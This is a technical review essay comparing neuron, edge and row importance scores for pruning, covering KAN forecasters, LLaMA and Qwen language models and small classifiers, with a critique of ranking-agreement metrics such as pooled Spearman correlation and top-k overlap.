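An importance ranking could appear to work because of the network's design rather than anything it has learned. Alves and Vicente found a case of this in their language-model KAN. Four basic shapes accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation among its edge curves, both in the trained network and in an untrained one. Each curve was built from only six functions, so almost any set of weights would have given the same figure.

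Mysore checked for this problem by replacing trained weights with random ones and deleting the top 50 edges on Weather again. The deletion had raised the error by 220 millionths with the trained weights. The rise was zero when all the KAN weights were randomised, and 74 millionths when only the spline coefficients were randomised and the SiLU weights were kept.

This shows that the damage depends on learned weights. It is weaker evidence that $R$ identifies the important edges, because random weights could produce much narrower curves, or later layers that barely respond to them. In either case, deleting edges would have no effect, however they were ranked. A stricter check would keep the trained network and shuffle the ranges among its edges, but this is the same as deleting random edges, which Mysore had already done. The randomisation check also does not test whether $R$ is better than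 $I$.

### Range against data-weighted importance

The comparison with $I$ is in an appendix. It covers Weather and two electricity transformer datasets, ETTm1 and ETTh1, and uses 20 random selections as a control. The table again gives changes in mean squared error in millionths.

| Dataset | Edges deleted | Top by $R$ | Top by $I$ | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5 | 14 | 0.55 | −0.21 |
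| Weather | 10 | 44 | 1.0 | −0.12 |
| Weather | 20 | 90 | 3.4 | −0.90 |
| Weather | 50 | 220 | 11 | −0.51 |
| ETTm1 | 10 | 0.60 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| ETTm1 | 50 | 2.1 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| ETTh1 | 10 | −0.12 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| ETTh1 | 50 | −0.48 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

On ETTh1, every change in error is too small to distinguish from noise, and deleting the edges with the highest $R$ lowers the error slightly. $R$ still ranks the edges, but because it is a local score, it does not show that their branch contributes almost nothing to the forecast.

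The gate explains less about the result on ETTm1. Its average there is 0.041, nearly the same as on Weather, but deleting the top 50 edges by $R$ does only about a hundredth as much damage as on Weather. The KAN's outputs may be smaller on ETTm1, which the average gate would not show. The comparison between the two scores therefore depends mainly on the Weather results, and apparently on a single trained network, because the repeat with three networks tested only $R$.

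On Weather, the poor result for $I$ is more remarkable than the good one for $R$, because $I$ uses both activations and gradients yet did barely better than chance at finding the edges that matter most. In the test with 50 random selections, deleting five random edges changed the error by 0 ± 1 millionths, and deleting ten changed it by 0 ± 2. Deleting the top five or ten edges by $I$ changed the error by amounts within those ranges. The top edges by $I$ clearly stood out only when 50 were deleted, which raised the error by 11 millionths, compared with −1 ± 5 for random deletion.

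That is hard to reconcile with how $I$ works. Zeroing one first-layer edge changes a node's value only slightly, so a first-order estimate of the effect on the output should be accurate. Activation times gradient worked well even when Dhamdhere and colleagues zeroed whole filters, which is a much larger change.

Constant offsets don't explain the gap either. If zeroing some edges did damage because it removed a large offset, $I$ should have been the better score for finding those edges, since only $I$ includes offsets. The gate is also an unlikely explanation, because on any one input it scales the gradients of all the edges behind it by the same factor.

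Cancellation between the 96 forecast steps, or the use of absolute rather than squared changes, could lower the rank of a damaging edge under $I$. However, these effects are unlikely to have pushed nearly all of the damaging edges out of the top 50.

### The filter on the candidates

The most likely explanation is that Mysore computed $I$ with what the appendix calls a top-200 prefilter. The appendix does not explain how the filter chose its 200 edges, which make up 0.24 per cent of the layer. Another table lists the three edges with the widest ranges on Weather and gives their ranks under $I$ as greater than 200, out of 200 scored edges.

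The filter can't have selected the 200 edges with the highest $R$ in the same layer, since the top three would then have been included. Two possibilities fit the description:

- Mysore computed $I$ for every edge and kept the 200 highest. The comparison would then be fair, and the widest edges really would have a low $I$.
- Some other quantity, such as the size of the weights, selected 200 edges before Mysore computed $I$. The ranking by $I$ could then contain only those edges, however important the others were.

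The phrase "scored edges" suggests the second possibility but doesn't prove it. The source code would show which is correct. Mysore included an anonymised copy in the supplementary material for reviewers and planned to release the code with documentation.

The effects of deleting single edges give another reason to suspect the filter. Mysore numbers each edge by its input and the node it feeds, and reports these results for the three widest:

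| Edge | Shape of curve | Change in error (millionths) |
|---|---|---|
| 1299→17 | S-curve | 0.06 |
| 1299→8 | Oscillating | −0.28 |
| 1308→2 | Kinked | 14 |

Mysore describes these effects as near zero, which is true relative to an error of 0.15. But deleting 1308→2 alone does as much damage as deleting all five of the widest edges, so the advantage of $R$ in the top-five comparison may depend on that one edge, which the ranking by $I$ left out. Deleting an edge with a very wide range can also do no damage, as with the other two edges.

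The rise in error from deleting 1308→2 gives a rough estimate of where it should rank under $I$. In a well-trained network, deleting an edge should raise the error by about the average squared change in the forecast. Deleting 1308→2 raises the error by 14 millionths, which corresponds to a typical change of about 0.0037, the square root of 0.000014. Deleting the top five edges by $I$ together raises it by 0.55 millionths, which corresponds to a change of about 0.0007. If 1308→2 moves the forecast five times as far as those five edges combined, a complete ranking by $I$ should probably place it above them.

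The estimate could be wrong because the rise in error also includes a term that depends on the network's existing mistakes, and the negative result for 1299→8 shows that this term isn't always negligible. The top five by $I$ might also partly cancel one another, or 1308→2 might raise some forecast steps and lower others. A few measurements could rule out these possibilities.

Mysore also tried a combined score, $R \times I$, which gave the same deletion results as $I$ alone. Mysore suggests that the two scores contain overlapping information. But if the overlap were large, one would expect deletions based on $R$ alone and on $I$ alone to do similar damage, and they didn't.

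A shared set of candidates would help explain the result. If only 200 edges have a value for $I$, only those edges can have a value for the product, so the combined score can't select 1308→2 either. For the two scores to choose the same top edges, $I$ must also vary much more than $R$ among the candidates. For example, if the candidates' ranges differ by at most a factor of two and each edge's $I$ is at least three times the next-highest, multiplying by $R$ leaves the order unchanged. The two scores could also choose the same top edges in a complete ranking if the edges with the widest ranges had a very low $I$, so we can't tell from the combined score which kind of filter Mysore used.

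The deletion tests are good evidence that, where the KAN contributes to the forecast, deleting the edges $R$ selects does more damage than deleting random ones. They do not establish that $R$ selects more damaging edges than $I$ does. On Weather, the comparison between the two scores may have been between the best of 83,968 edges and the best of 200.

### A rerun that would decide it

The filter saves less work than one might expect, because the edges that feed the same node share a gradient. With $h_j=\sum_i\phi_{ij}(z_i)$ as the value of node $j$,

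$$I_{ij}=\mathbb E\left[\,|\phi_{ij}(z_i)|\;\left|\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial h_j}\right|\,\right].$$

The first layer has only 64 nodes, and one backward pass gives all 64 gradients for an example. The forward pass already evaluates the curves that give the edge outputs. For 1,000 examples, $I$ requires about 84 million products of an output and a gradient. A modern graphics processor can compute these in well under a second, so there is little reason to score only 200 edges.

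The decisive test is to compute $I$ for all 83,968 edges on training data and repeat the deletions on Weather and Solar. If deleting the top 50 edges by $I$ then raises Weather's error by close to 220 millionths, the filter caused the gap. If it still raises the error by about 11 millionths, $R$ has a real advantage in this network. Ranking the original 200 candidates by $R$ and deleting the top 50 would also help. If $R$ does no better than $I$ within that set, its advantage came from having more edges to choose from.

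If $R$ still performs better, the shared gradients can help show why. Among the 1,312 edges that feed one node, $R$ and $I$ can differ only in how they treat the curves and their inputs, apart from the extra weight that $I$ gives to examples with steep gradients. If the rankings agree within each node but not across the whole layer, the difference comes mainly from the later layers. If they disagree within nodes, the cause must be coverage, curve shape or offsets. Giving the 96 forecast steps random signs before adding their gradients would show whether cancellation between steps had lowered $I$ for the damaging edges.

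The rerun should replace edges with their average outputs as well as with zero, because $R$ bounds the damage only when the averages are used. It should also delete the top 50 edges all at once and compare the damage with the total from deleting each one separately, to show how much the edges' effects reinforce one another.

Finally, both scores need testing on more than one network. Mysore trained the earlier model from ten random starting points on each of four datasets. The gated network takes 2 to 30 minutes to train on an H100 GPU, depending on the dataset, so training ten networks each on Weather and Solar would take at most ten hours.

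## Weight, activation and attribution scores in language models

In experiments on language models, every score ranks every component, which avoids the main problem with Mysore's comparison. Eswar and colleagues tested seven scores for weight rows on five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They report the most detail for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has 1,376,256 rows. Each of its 32 blocks has four weight matrices for attention, the step that moves information between words, and three for an MLP, called the gate, up and down matrices.

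For each score, they ranked the rows of all the matrices together, zeroed the lowest-ranked or highest-ranked rows, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text without retraining. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error in nats. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens (words or parts of words). The intact LLaMA-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6. Its vocabulary contains about 128,000 tokens, so a model with a perplexity above about 128,000 does worse than guessing uniformly at random.

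### The seven scores

Weight magnitude is the only data-free score in the comparison, apart from a random ranking. The other five scores use 128 short Wikipedia passages. Mean activation (the average size of a row's output) and Wanda are local, like magnitude, while integrated gradients (here with 16 steps from an all-zero input) and layer-wise relevance propagation depend on later layers. Relevance propagation works backwards from the model's prediction, dividing each component's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The fifth score averages a row's ranks under integrated gradients and relevance propagation.

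Wanda originally scored individual weights rather than rows. *Scalpel and Brush* explains that the score includes activations because some are far larger than the rest in large language models, which makes a weight's size alone a poor guide to its contribution. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a study of compressing a Polish language model, gives the score as $|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2$, where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over a small dataset. Zeroing $W_{ij}$ changes the row's output by $W_{ij}x_j$, so the score is proportional to the typical size of that change. The score does not measure how the change affects later layers, but Wanda makes up for this by comparing each weight only with others in the same row. These weights all affect later layers through the same output, so downstream sensitivity is the same for all of them.

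Eswar and colleagues needed a score for whole rows, so they added up the weights' scores:

$$s_i=\sum_j|W_{ij}|\,\mathrm{RMS}(X_j),$$

where RMS is the root mean square. This is an upper limit on the typical size of the row's output, because inputs can cancel. It also compares rows that feed different parts of the network, so downstream sensitivity no longer drops out. And because it is a sum, it tends to favour rows with more inputs. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a row of the down matrix has 14,336 inputs and every other row has 4,096. The results for Wanda below are therefore evidence about this adaptation, not about the usual method, which *PALS* (2026) describes as removing the same share of weights from every layer.

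### Perplexity after removing rows

The table shows perplexity for LLaMA-3.1-8B with 30 per cent of its rows removed. The last column gives the difference between the two results in prediction error, measured in nats. A good importance score should have a low first number and a large difference.

| Score | Lowest-ranked removed | Highest-ranked removed | Difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 10.1 |
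| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 9.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 9.2 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 1.9 |
| Wanda (adapted) | 360,083 | 976,078 | 1.0 |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −0.2 |
| Weight magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 0.7 |

On all five models, removing the lowest-ranked 30 per cent gave perplexities between 98 and 993 when integrated gradients or relevance propagation set the ranking, but at least 48,000 when any local score did.

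Pruning by relevance propagation gave far lower perplexity than pruning by the local scores or at random, but almost equally poor accuracy on language tasks. Removing only 10 per cent of the rows reduced average accuracy on eight tasks from 67 per cent to 58 per cent with integrated gradients, 33 per cent with relevance propagation, 28 to 30 per cent with the local scores, and 31 per cent with random removal.

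At 30 per cent, most of the models are also too damaged for their order to mean much. Removing 5 per cent is more informative:

| Model | Intact | Random | Magnitude | Wanda | Mean activation | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 993 | 13,100 | 844 | 430 | 21.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 419 | 12,700 | 12,000 | 495 | 18.2 | 17.2 |
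| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 5,647 | 91,800 | 77,800 | 4,175 | 71.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 35.0 | 17,200 | 1,398 | 304 | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 34.5 | 186,000 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 26.1 | 45.1 |

Removing the rows with the smallest weights did more damage than removing random rows on every model. The random figures are rough, however, as a second set of random removals gave 101 instead of 5,647 on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 15,100 instead of 993 on LLaMA-3.2-1B. A few rows are probably so important that removing them ruins the model, and a random selection may or may not include them. On the other four models, removing the rows with the smallest weights did more damage than either random set.

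Using data helped at this level, even without information about later layers. Perplexity under mean activation was at least 20 times lower than under magnitude on every model. On Gemma-3-12B, mean activation and Wanda also did better than the scores that depend on later layers. Perplexity stayed at 19.0 with 10 per cent of the rows removed, which suggests that text never activates those rows. Gemma-3-12B also accepts images, so the rows may belong to its image encoder. This explanation is incomplete, because relevance propagation and integrated gradients should also have ranked such rows as least important.

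Mean activation was also good at finding rows the model needs. Removing the highest-ranked 5 per cent of rows from LLaMA-3.1-8B raised perplexity to 715,000 under mean activation, 653,000 under integrated gradients and 611,000 under relevance propagation, compared with 38,100 under Wanda and 21,800 under magnitude. So on this model, mean activation failed mainly at identifying rows that are safe to remove.

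### Which scores agree

The Spearman correlations between the scores on LLaMA-3.1-8B fall into two groups:

| | Wanda | Mean activation | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | 0.72 | 0.71 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Wanda | – | 0.88 | −0.43 | −0.58 |
| Mean activation | – | – | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Relevance propagation | – | – | – | 0.65 |

The sets of rows that each score would remove first show the same pattern. Among attention rows, the 30 per cent with the lowest magnitude had a Jaccard overlap of 0.63 with Wanda's set, 0.61 with mean activation's and only 0.08 with relevance propagation's. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of 0.18, sharing 9 per cent of the rows out of a combined 51 per cent. Among MLP rows, magnitude's set had an overlap of 0.34 with Wanda's, 0.28 with mean activation's and again 0.08 with relevance propagation's.

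Magnitude, which uses no data, agrees with the two local scores that do, and all three disagree with the scores that depend on later layers. Accounting for later layers therefore changes the ranking more than adding data to a local score does.

The division is less sharp on Qwen3-8B, where magnitude's correlation is 0.45 with Wanda, 0.32 with mean activation and about zero with relevance propagation and integrated gradients. Eswar and colleagues also did not test any data-free score that depends on later layers, such as SynFlow, so their results can't show whether depending on later layers is enough for a score to match integrated gradients or whether the score must also use data.

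The negative correlations on LLaMA-3.1-8B probably come largely from how the scores change with depth. Magnitude and Wanda scores increase towards the last layers, while relevance propagation and integrated gradients scores are highest in the early and middle layers. When all layers share one ranking, pruning by magnitude or Wanda therefore tends to remove rows from early layers first, and damage there affects all later layers.

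### How much is the choice of layer

Eswar and colleagues checked this with a control that removes as many rows from each layer as a given score does, but picks the rows at random. They count each weight matrix as a layer, so the control probably matches the score in how many rows it removes from each type of matrix, such as attention or MLP, as well as at each depth.

| Rows removed (30%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
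|---|---|---|
| Random, pooled | 762,286 | 7,190,000 |
| Random, with relevance propagation's layer counts | 459 | 649 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 724 |
| Random, with integrated gradients' layer counts | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 229 |

They compare the controls with the combined score's 66.1 and conclude that layer choice doesn't explain its advantage. Comparing each control with the score whose layer counts it copies leads to a different conclusion. On both models, removing random rows with relevance propagation's layer counts worked slightly better than removing the rows it had chosen. Relevance propagation's advantage over random removal therefore seems to come entirely from choosing which layers to cut.

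Integrated gradients does choose rows well within layers, but layer choice still accounts for most of its advantage. Measured as prediction error, the share on LLaMA-3.1-8B is

$$\frac{\ln 762{,}286-\ln 1{,}301}{\ln 762{,}286-\ln 97.8}=\frac{6.4}{9.0}\approx 0.71,$$

and on Qwen3-8B it is 0.74. Starting from blind guessing instead of random removal lowers the LLaMA figure to 0.64. The choice of rows within layers then reduces perplexity by a further factor of 13 or 14. Eswar and colleagues also used row removal to make models refuse harmful requests, and there the choice of rows within layers mattered a great deal.

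So local scores do differ from those that depend on later layers, but much of the difference concerns how important each layer is. Measuring that doesn't require a score for every row. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 224 weight matrices, so one could zero a random 30 per cent of each in turn and measure the damage in 224 runs. Eswar and colleagues did not test how well local scores identify important rows when the number selected from each layer is already fixed. One could do this by ranking rows by magnitude or mean activation within each matrix and selecting as many from each layer as integrated gradients does.

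### Taking equal shares from every layer

Other studies have compared scores while removing the same share from each layer. Behera and colleagues score an MLP neuron by removing its row from a weight matrix and measuring how much the matrix's singular values shift. These values describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. One data-free version uses absolute weights, and another separates positive from negative weights. A third, data-dependent version multiplies each row by the neuron's mean absolute activation on 16 text samples. All three are local, so comparing them isolates the effect of adding data.

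The table shows average accuracy on five tasks, without retraining. The intact models score 69.00 (LLaMA-2-7B) and 72.24 (Phi-2).

| Model and neurons removed | Absolute weights | Signs separated | With activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 20% | 61.48 | 62.70 | 62.02 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 25% | 57.79 | 57.20 | 59.08 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 30% | 56.57 | 57.57 | 57.05 |
| Phi-2, 25% | 57.45 | 55.09 | 55.60 |
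| Phi-2, 30% | 51.96 | 48.14 | 52.55 |

Behera and colleagues report that data-free scoring matches or beats the version with activations in three of the five settings. That count uses the better of the two data-free versions in each setting, and someone without test data couldn't know in advance which one that would be. On its own, the absolute-weight version is ahead in one setting and the version with separated signs in two. Average accuracy is 57.1 with absolute weights and 57.3 with activations, so adding data made very little difference.

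Choosing how much to remove from each layer may matter more. When Behera and colleagues used the data-free score to set these amounts for LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy at a nominal 25 per cent removal rose from 57.79 to 61.40. Part of that gain comes from removing less, because the actual share fell to 22.8 per cent. The score is slow to compute for a data-free method, taking about 70 minutes on LLaMA-2-7B. Eswar and colleagues collected all the data-dependent scores for one model in less than 15 minutes.

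Activation size did much better as a score when *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) tested it within layers. The paper scores a neuron's impact by its absolute output, a measure of the same kind as mean activation. To check this score, the researchers ranked the up-matrix neurons in each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, divided them into groups of 50, and removed the corresponding group from every layer at once, about 1,400 neurons at a time. Across the 122 groups, average impact had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the absolute change in prediction error.

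This is consistent with the poor result for mean activation in a pooled ranking. The Qwen3 test compares neurons of one type and takes equal numbers from each layer, so its result doesn't depend on how well the score identifies which layers matter. The correlation may also depend heavily on the top of the ranking. Removing the top group changed the error 159 times as much as removing neurons from the middle, and one such extreme point can dominate a Pearson correlation. The correlation therefore gives little assurance about the order of the other neurons.

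Removing neurons with a large average output did not always do harm, even when they ranked near the top. When the same researchers removed 28 neurons with the highest average impact (25 according to their table), average accuracy on six tests fell only from 60.6 to 60.3 per cent. Removing the same number of neurons whose impact differed most between a target task and random text reduced accuracy to 42.8 per cent.

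Gradients seem to help more when pruning is heavy. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) compares weight magnitude with gradient-based scores on three language models. The scores performed similarly under light pruning. At 50 per cent sparsity, Mistral-7B kept 78.9 per cent of its original performance when pruned by magnitude and 89.7 per cent when pruned by a low-rank score that uses gradients. Magnitude uses neither data nor downstream information, so this comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

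### Stable rankings that are wrong

A score that gives nearly the same ranking on different samples is not necessarily good at finding removable rows, though people sometimes trust scores for this stability. Eswar and colleagues computed each score on LLaMA-3.1-8B from 8 passages and again from all 128. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.9998 for Wanda, 0.994 for mean activation, 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for relevance propagation. Wanda and mean activation were much worse than the other two at finding removable rows, and the same was true on Qwen3-8B.

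Weight magnitude uses no samples, so its ranking is perfectly stable, yet it did worse than random removal. Wanda's stability comes partly from the weights in its formula, which do not depend on the samples either. A ranking pooled across layers can also hide instability within them. If the scores of 32 equally large blocks did not overlap, randomly shuffling the rows within every block would still leave a correlation of 0.999 with the original ranking.

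Changing the source of the text had a similarly small effect on the local scores. When Eswar and colleagues used web pages instead of Wikipedia, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.9998 for Wanda and 0.993 for mean activation. Integrated gradients changed more, with a correlation of 0.970, and perplexity after removing 30 per cent of the rows rose from 98 to 206. This was still far lower than the perplexity with any local score.

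*GPrune-LLM* (2026) presents a pruning method that checks how stable each neuron's rank is across kinds of text. It warns that small samples bias activation-based rankings, and cites evidence that the choice of sample can substantially change the result of pruning, especially when a large share is removed. Eswar and colleagues' high correlations for Wanda and mean activation don't rule this out, because both of their samples were general text and their rankings pooled all the layers. Checking stability is worthwhile because a ranking that changes with every sample is hard to use. But the check detects only sampling noise, so it can miss a score that is stable but measures the wrong thing.

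### Weight norms and the words a neuron promotes

Scores can also be tested on how well they identify the neurons behind a single prediction. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) selected the top ten MLP neurons for each factual question under several scores, zeroed them, and measured the probability of the correct word. They used 3,141 sentences for Llama-7B and 1,350 for GPT-2-large.

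One baseline is the weight norm, the length of a neuron's output weight vector. It needs no data and is local. Another score, called ranking in vocabulary space, multiplies those weights by the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for each word, and uses the correct word's rank in the result. This requires knowing the correct word but not running the model on any text. It accounts for the last step of the network but not the layers in between, so it partly fills the gap left by Eswar and colleagues, who had no data-free score that accounts for downstream computation.

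| Score used to pick ten neurons | Uses activations | Looks downstream | Llama-7B | GPT-2-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | – | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| Weight norm | No | No | 21.3% | 7.1% |
| Activation size | Yes | No | 22.9% | 8.6% |
| Activation size × weight norm | Yes | No | 22.6% | 8.1% |
| Rank of the correct word | No | Yes | 18.1% | 5.8% |
| Activation size × rank of the word | Yes | Yes | 13.0% | 4.0% |
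| Increase in the word's log-probability | Yes | Yes | 9.2% | 3.4% |

Here, too, accounting for a neuron's downstream effects mattered more than using activations. Neither the weight norm nor activation size identified neurons that supported the correct word, but the data-free word ranking did. Adding activations to the word ranking improved it considerably. The test favours scores that use the correct word, because it measures that word's probability, and a neuron with a large weight norm may matter a great deal for other words.

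Removing the neurons with the largest activations made the correct word more likely. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that such neurons may support competing words. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies activation by weight norm to capture both how strongly a neuron responds and how much it affects later layers. The removal result is a problem for this argument. The norm measures how far a neuron moves the residual stream, but not whether later layers respond to a move in that direction. The paper's masking experiments do support its choice of neurons for safety behaviour, so the product may work better for some purposes than others.

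Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, found the same failure of the weight norm on GPT-2-large but a very different result for activation size. They removed ten neurons and measured the probability of the last word in hateful comments from Wikipedia. The average probability was 0.987 when they chose neurons by weight norm, 0.396 by the product and 0.007 by activation size. They tested only ten sentences, so the result may not generalise. The model could also be almost certain of the last word in these sentences, so general damage could only lower its probability. A probability that starts at 7 per cent can instead rise if the damage weakens competing words.

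The weights can also show which later neurons respond to an earlier one. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, score the influence of component $s$ on a later neuron $i$ as

$$\langle w_i,u_s\rangle^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat c_s),$$

where $u_s$ is the direction in which the component writes, $w_i$ contains the later neuron's input weights, and $\hat c_s$ is the component's activation after normalisation. Only the variance requires data, and because it ignores constant offsets it suits mean ablation, which they use in their tests. The other factor comes from the weights alone and is close to zero for most pairs, so one can rule out most connections as unimportant before running the model at all.

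## How to tell whether two rankings agree, and which is right

In a small enough network, one can remove every neuron in turn and compare its score with the damage its removal causes. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shannon observables* with ten networks trained to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST, each of which includes three hidden layers of only five neurons. They set these neurons to zero one at a time, without retraining, and accuracy on 60,000 test images fell by an average of 2.8 to 16.9 per cent, depending on the layer.

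The table shows the Spearman correlation between each of six scores and the damage. Activation times gradient is like $I$, except that it uses the gradient of the prediction error instead of the gradient of the output. Unique information, the researchers' own score, is the share of a layer's information about the digit that only the neuron being scored provides.

| Score | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | All three pooled |
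|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Incoming weight norm | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Outgoing weight norm | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| Spread of activations | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Unique information | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

### How pooling reverses a correlation

Judging by the last column alone, one would conclude that activation times gradient tends to rank neurons backwards. Yet its correlation is positive, though weak, within every layer. The sign changes because a pooled correlation also compares neurons from different layers, and the layers with higher scores need not be the ones where removal does more damage. An invented example with two layers shows the effect:

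| | Scores | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 |
| Layer B | 11, 12, 13 | 1, 2, 3 |

The score orders the neurons perfectly within each layer. When we pool the layers, every neuron's two ranks differ by three, so the squared differences sum to 54 and $\rho = 1-324/210 = -0.54$.

The outgoing weight norm reverses in the same way. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that raw norms from different layers are not comparable, because the number of weights in a neuron's vector depends on the width of the neighbouring layer.

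A pooled correlation can be statistically significant and still be misleading. The pooled correlation of −0.30 has a p-value of 0.0002, but only one of the three within-layer correlations for the same score is significant at the 5 per cent level. Each within-layer correlation is based on only 50 neurons, and in samples that small, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.28 in either direction. The 50 neurons also come from ten separately trained networks, so differences between networks could distort the within-layer correlations too. Ranking the five neurons of each layer separately in each network, and then averaging the results, would avoid this distortion.

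The weak result for activation times gradient is surprising, because Dhamdhere and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 when they zeroed filters. One likely reason is that the researchers computed the importance score from the prediction error on training images. The networks classify 99.89 per cent of those images correctly, so the error is probably almost flat there. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead used the network's score for a label, which can still have a steep gradient when the answer is correct.

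Some researchers rescale scores before pooling them. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) maps the 5th percentile of each layer's scores to 0 and the 95th to 1. But the choice of rescaling can change the result. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) compares several scores with the measured importance of neurons in an image classifier and reports that weight size and gradient-based scores can correlate well under one rescaling and poorly under another.

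Rescaling also discards the information in the raw scores about which layers matter. That information accounted for most of the advantage of integrated gradients in the language models of the previous section. It seems better to report correlations within layers and measure the importance of whole layers separately.

### Whole lists and short lists

In a long list, Spearman correlation and top-$k$ overlap can give opposite answers. Suppose two scores rank 1,000 components identically, except that the components in places 1 to 10 under one score are in places 11 to 20 under the other, and vice versa. The correlation is 0.99999, but the top-ten sets share no components. If the scores instead agree on the top ten and order the other 990 at random, the overlap is 1 and the correlation is about 0.03.

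For pruning, the overlap that matters is between the $k$ lowest-ranked components in each list, where $k$ is the number to delete. If $k$ is undecided, the within-layer correlation is a reasonable summary, because the cut-off could fall anywhere.

An explanation usually concerns only the few top-ranked components. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) compared six methods that rank a language model's neurons by their connection to a concept, such as a part of speech. They measured agreement by the Jaccard overlap of the top neurons, because the order of neurons unrelated to the concept is mostly noise. The method that agreed best with the others had an average overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.02 for a random selection. They treat such agreement as a sign that a method has found the right neurons, which is plausible, but agreement can't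 replace a test that removes the neurons.

Reporting both measures takes almost no extra work. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* reports both when checking whether retraining changes the importance of a pruned network's 128 remaining channels. The Spearman correlation between the scores before and after retraining was 0.81, and 14 of the top 16 channels stayed in the top 16. Two random sets of $k$ components out of $n$ share $k^2/n$ on average, which is 2 here.

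### Different neurons, similar damage

Two scores can choose almost entirely different components and still be equally good for pruning. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues found this in *Pruning by Explaining* (2019), using networks trained to classify points on a plane, each with 3,000 hidden neurons in three layers. Deleting the 1,000 neurons with the smallest weights, or the 1,000 with the lowest relevance under layer-wise relevance propagation, left the boundaries between classes largely intact, but deleting the 1,000 with the lowest activation times gradient badly damaged them.

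One would therefore expect relevance and weight size to pick similar neurons. The table shows the percentage of neurons shared between relevance propagation's selection and each of the other two, for the 250 ranked lowest and the 250 ranked highest.

| Task | Lowest 250: weight size | Lowest 250: activation × gradient | Highest 250: weight size | Highest 250: activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
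| Moons | 0.2 | 0.6 | 8.3 | 36.1 |
| Circles | 3.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 38.9 |
| Four classes | 9.8 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 31.2 |

Two random sets of 250 neurons would share 8.3 per cent of their members on average. On the first two tasks, the rankings by relevance and by weight size overlap no more than chance for the most important neurons, and less than chance for the least important. In every row, relevance shares more neurons with activation times gradient than with weight size, although pruning by activation times gradient had a very different effect from pruning by relevance. The comparison is imperfect because overlap was measured on sets of 250, while the damage test removed 1,000 neurons, and random sets of that size would share a third.

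The probable cause is redundancy, since 3,000 neurons are far more than these tasks need. Some neurons may do nothing. A neuron that never fires gets zero relevance however large its weights are, so the two scores could rank different harmless neurons lowest. Other neurons may duplicate each other. Suppose six neurons form three identical pairs, and the next layer needs only one neuron from each pair. Pruning by one score could delete the first neuron in every pair, while pruning by the other deletes the second. The two sets share no neurons and deleting either one does no damage, but deleting both would destroy the network.

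Gutknecht and colleagues deliberately trained redundancy into more digit classifiers. On every training example, they silenced one random neuron in a chosen layer, so the other neurons had to compensate. Overall accuracy barely changed, but removing a single neuron from that layer now reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 per cent on average.

Redundancy also occurs in networks trained without this. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) removed 2,720 channels from image classifiers, one at a time. When a removal raised the prediction error by more than 0.001, they replaced the channel with an estimate computed from eight other channels in its layer. The replacement helped in 84 per cent of these cases and undid a median of 69 per cent of the damage. An unmodified network doesn't make this substitution, which may be why redundancy was only a weak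 guide to the damage from removal alone. Adding a measure of redundancy to a score based on how strongly each channel responds to its inputs raised the score's correlation with low damage from 0.13 to 0.17.

### Scores that measure nearly the same thing

Agreement can also be uninformative if the two scores use nearly the same formula. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) compared scores for the filters of image classifiers. Four of them use only the weights: a filter's L1 norm, its L2 norm, its distance from the layer's geometric median, and the sum of its distances from the other filters. Within most layers, the Spearman correlations between these four scores exceeded 0.9.

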